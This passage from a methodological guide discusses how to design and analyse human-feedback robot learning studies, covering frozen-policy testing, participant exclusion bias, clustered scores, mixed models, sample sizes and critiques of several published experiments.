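After a live study, the team can also separate the two influences with the relabelling test that Knox and colleagues proposed, in which one fixed function labels every agent's moves. Suppose robots with the improved algorithm succeed in 80% of tests and robots with the basic one in 60%. After relabelling, new robots trained on the two sets of moves succeed in 78% and 62%. The gap shrinks only from 20 points to 16, so the moves themselves can account for most of it. The test takes only computer time once someone has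 written a function that labels moves correctly, which is possible only for tasks with a known solution.

Another option is to have every live trainer grade the same short set of clips before and after training. This adds perhaps ten minutes per person and shows whether trainers in the two conditions came to judge the same behaviour differently.

### Testing a robot that has stopped learning

The team measured its robots while they were still learning. A learning robot may make random moves to explore, so its performance can understate what it has learned. Suppose it chooses at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those choices are right. Even if it has learned the 19-move route perfectly, it will complete it without a mistake in only 0.925¹⁹, or 23%, of attempts. If the improved algorithm explores less than the basic one, it will look better for that reason alone.

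The solution is to copy the policy at fixed points, stop all learning and exploration in the copy, and test it without a trainer. Knox and colleagues did this with their Tetris agents after every 80 moves, and had each frozen copy play 20 games. In a simulation this takes little time and doesn't interrupt the trainer. On a physical robot, 20 walks to the water would take at least five minutes at each test point.

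The team should also decide in advance which test result to report. A robot with a true success rate of 50% will often score 40% or 60% in 20 attempts, because the standard error is 11 percentage points. If the team runs this 20-attempt test ten times during training and reports the best score, that score will average about 67%, even if the robot never improves.

### Dropping participants because of their results

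Leaving out failed robots can reverse a result. Suppose 20 people train robots with each algorithm, and each robot receives a test score.

| | Basic algorithm | Improved algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that learned | 10, averaging 100 | 5, averaging 120 |
| Robots that failed | 10, scoring 0 | 15, scoring 0 |
| Average of all robots | 50 | 30 |
| Average after dropping failures | 100 | 120 |

The improved algorithm is worse for most people, but dropping failures makes it look better.

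Selecting participants by their results is very tempting when those results fall into two clusters. In Knox and colleagues' experiment on misbehaving agents, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game late in training and 47 cleared more than 100. Only two cleared between 5 and 20. An average describes hardly any of these agents, so a paper should also report the share that learned. Knox and colleagues put their cut-off for good trainers in the gap between the clusters. They acknowledge that selecting people this way biases performance and base their conclusions about performance on the full set.

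Exclusions for low effort can cause the same problem. The same researchers removed two people from the group with normal agents (one for giving too little feedback and one for stopping early), four from the group whose agents misbehaved when ignored (three and one), and nine from the yoked control group (five and four). If the agents' behaviour caused people to give up, these exclusions hid part of its effect. In a yoked design, excluding one participant also means excluding their matched partner.

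It is safer to exclude people only for reasons that arose before they interacted with the agent, such as failing a comprehension test. Everyone else stays in the analysis, including people who gave up, who are scored on their last frozen policy. Keeping them makes the results noisier, so the study needs more participants, but the groups remain comparable.

### Fifty training runs from ten people

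Once the design is sound, the team has to decide what counts as one result. Suppose ten people each provide feedback for five training runs, which gives 50 scores. Scores from the same person resemble each other, because the same person's judgement lies behind all of them. The effective number of independent scores is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of scores, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same person. With ρ = 0.6, this gives 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 50 / 3.4, or about 15.

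| Participants | Runs per participant | Total runs | Effective number at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 31 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 16 |

More runs average out randomness in training but don't make up for having few participants. With ten participants and ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.6, or about 17, regardless of the number of runs.

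Treating the 50 scores as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8. If two such groups did not truly differ, a team testing at the 5% level would still get a "significant" difference almost 30% of the time.

Kharyal and colleagues avoided this mistake. They trained five agents from each person's ratings, but the figures in their statistical table match a test that used one average per person. They could have used a paired test, because the same people's ratings trained both algorithms.

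The order effect that Srivastava and colleagues reported is harder to assess because their table lists F = 0.25 with p = 0.0026, and these can't both be right. The other numbers in the table give an F of about 9.2, which would fit the p-value if the analysis had roughly 250 degrees of freedom. But with 24 people each training four agents, there are only 96 pairs of person and agent. The researchers therefore probably counted each training attempt as a separate result, which would make the effect look more certain than it is.

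A mixed model deals with repeated scores directly. In its simplest form,

score = a + b × condition + u + e.

Here condition is 0 for the control and 1 for the treatment, a is the average control score, and b is the effect of the treatment. u is how far this participant's scores tend to lie from the average, and e is the remaining variation between runs. The software estimates the variances of u and e. If these are 60 and 40, then ρ = 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6, and the model widens the uncertainty about b accordingly.

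If each person tries both conditions, the model should also let b differ from person to person. Otherwise, a large benefit for a few people can look like a reliable benefit for everyone. If all participants judge the same clips, a similar term for each clip accounts for the chance that other clips would have given a different result.

When every participant contributes the same number of runs, a team can average each participant's scores and compare the averages. This gives nearly the same answer as a mixed model and is easier to check. Mixed models are more useful when some participants contribute more runs than others, but with only ten participants they can't accurately estimate how much people vary.

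### How many participants a study needs

Researchers often call an effect moderate if it equals half the standard deviation of the scores (d = 0.5). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% level, a comparison of two separate groups needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each. For d = 0.5 this gives 63, and a small correction raises it to 64, or 128 people in total. If each person tries both conditions and their two scores have a correlation of 0.5, 34 people are enough. This saving is the main reason to accept the risk of order effects.

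Repeating the training run with each person helps a little. With five runs per person and a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between one person's runs, the variance of a person's average is 0.6 + 0.4 / 5 = 0.68 times the variance of a single run. The study then needs about 44 people per group instead of 64.

Many robot studies are much smaller. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from human feedback. They list ten with fewer than 25 participants and five with 25 or more. If 24 people each try both conditions, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least 0.6 times the standard deviation of the per-person differences. With two groups of 12, the difference has to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of scores within each group. Coroiu and colleagues add that even the larger studies did not recruit people representative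 of the robots' intended users.

They also recorded what each study measured.

| Measure | Studies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | 8 |
| How efficiently the robot learned | 7 |
| How well the robot did its task | 7 |
| Participants' satisfaction | 5 |
| Participants' mental workload | 5 |
| Safety of the robot's actions | 4 |
| Correctness of feedback | 2 |
| Timing of feedback | 1 |
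| Trust | 1 |
| How safe participants felt | 1 |

The reviewed studies most often measured feedback by its amount, although a participant can easily give a lot of careless feedback. The review included only studies that measured effects on both the person and the robot, so studies of robot learning in general probably measure people's experience even less often.

### How the algorithm affects the trainer

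A trainer's experience affects how useful a method is, because people who find an agent frustrating are unlikely to keep training it. Krening and Feigh measured this experience directly in *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018). Their 24 participants taught two agents to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a simple grid world. One agent used Policy Shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other followed each spoken direction, such as "right", for a while before returning to its own choices. Both used the same underlying learning algorithm.

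The researchers randomly assigned people to start with one agent or the other, and let them stop whenever they were satisfied or had had enough. After each agent, participants rated their frustration and the agent's performance, intelligence, clarity and speed of response from 0 to 10. The agent that followed directions did significantly better on all five ratings. On average, it also took less time to train and earned more reward. The amount people said to each agent did not differ significantly.

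Using the same learning algorithm in both conditions removed one confound but left others. A direction selects one of four moves, while praise or criticism only indicates whether the last move was good. The software also had to classify free comments such as "You're wasting time" as positive or negative, whereas for directions it only had to recognise four words. The study therefore compares two complete systems rather than only two types of feedback. People might find Policy Shaping less frustrating if they could give praise and criticism with two keys.

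*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) describes a second experiment that isolated the causes better. Another 24 people trained four agents that used the same learning algorithm and understood the same four words. One agent followed each direction for five steps. Of the other three, one followed it for only one step, one waited two seconds before following it, and one decided at random whether to obey. Participants found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most frustrating. The five-step agent also earned more reward than the delayed and unreliable agents, with less training time and less input.

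The researchers conclude that people perform worse with the version they like least. But people may dislike an agent because it performs badly. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving all the agents the same scripted progress and varying only how they respond to directions. The task can also affect ratings. When Srivastava and colleagues tested similar agents in mazes that participants could only partly see, they rated the delayed agent about as highly as the one-step and five-step agents.

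Krening and Feigh point out that they might have rejected the five-step design if they had relied on a simulated teacher. Their simulated teacher gave advice on a random 20% of steps. With this teacher, an agent that followed each direction for five steps did better at first than an agent that followed it for one, but ended up worse because it kept walking into walls and the teacher rarely corrected it. A person would have noticed the problem and corrected the agent.

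Coded reward can also penalise an agent for doing what its trainer wants. In the rescue task, the shortest route passes next to the radiation and earns 102 points, while a safer route is two steps longer and earns 100. Someone who deliberately teaches the safer route will look like a slightly worse trainer. Asking trainers whether the agent did the task as they intended helps distinguish a deliberate choice from poor training.

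### Checking a comparison of two interfaces

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative to choosing between two clips. Its interface arranges many clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together, and lets people compare whole groups. Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both with this tool and with ordinary pairwise comparisons. After spending 30 minutes learning to use the tools, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each.

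The design avoids some of the faults in the Kermitbot example. All ten people used both tools, they spent the same amount of time on each, and the paper reports everyone's results. The average final reward was 1,043 with the groupwise tool and 648 with the pairwise tool, and the groupwise tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten comparisons.

If the tools were equally good, each participant's result would be like a fair coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 176 (17%) have seven or more heads. Including equally lopsided results in favour of the other tool doubles the probability to 34%. Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to claim statistical significance.

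A study of ten people was unlikely to show whether the groupwise tool was better. For a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, one tool had to win for at least nine of the ten. Even if the groupwise tool were better for 75% of people, a study of this size would reach that threshold only 24% of the time. With about 30 participants, the chance of a significant result would rise to 80%.

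The order in which participants used the tools is unclear. The paper says the researchers counterbalanced it, but the description of the procedure lists the pairwise tool first and the groupwise tool second. If all participants followed that order, they had 21 extra minutes of practice at judging Hopper before using the groupwise tool. Separate results for each order would settle this.

The instructions also differed. For both tools, participants were told that Hopper should move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. But only the groupwise tool came with advice on strategy, which was to follow the software's suggestions two thirds of the time. Some of the groupwise tool's benefit could come from that advice, and people without it might use the tool less well.

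Participants produced 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise tool than with the pairwise tool, and nine of the ten participants produced more with it. By chance, at least nine of ten would do so only about 1% of the time, or 2% counting both directions. However, the preferences are not all separate judgements. When someone prefers a group of six clips to a group of four, the software records six pairs from that single choice, and if the choice was wrong, several of the pairs may be wrong together.

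Preferences contradicted the coded reward 10.8% of the time with the groupwise tool and 12.8% of the time with the pairwise tool. But the tools presented different comparisons, and two clearly different groups are easier to compare than two similar clips, so the lower rate with the groupwise tool doesn't necessarily mean that people judged more carefully.

The paper's summary gives more prominence to an experiment with simulated teachers, in which the groupwise method improved final returns by "69.34%". This figure seems to be a difference on a normalised scale rather than a ratio of returns, because the paper reports that an intermediate method scored 41.3% above pairwise comparison and 28.04% below the full method, and these add up to exactly 69.34.

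The simulated comparison also favoured the groupwise method. The simulated groupwise teacher used the true rewards to choose which groups to compare, whereas the pairwise teacher had to accept the software's suggestions. The groupwise teacher also supplied 690 preferences on average, compared with 400 from the pairwise teacher. When the researchers limited both methods to the same number of preferences, the groupwise method's advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.078). Producing more preferences in the same time is a benefit, but the simulation gives little evidence that each preference is more useful.

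The participants found the groupwise tool more efficient and useful but harder to use. A follow-up could give 30 or more people the same advice on strategy for both tools, balance the order in which they use them and report the results for each. The researchers could also train several agents from each person's stored preferences and test them after learning has stopped, which would reduce the influence of luck without taking more of the participants' time.

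### What a paper should report

A reader can check most of these problems if a paper includes:

- who the trainers were, what they knew about the algorithm, and the full instructions for each condition
- how many people started, finished and left the analysis in each condition, and when the researchers chose the exclusion rules
- the order of conditions, with separate results for each order
- minutes of human work, including practice, and the number of judgements people made before the software turned them into training examples
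- results with shuffled or replayed feedback
- scores from frozen policies at test points chosen in advance
- one average score per participant and condition, the correlation between runs from the same person, and a confidence interval for the effect
- time-stamped logs of what the agent did and what the trainer pressed, so that other researchers can run the controls that are missing
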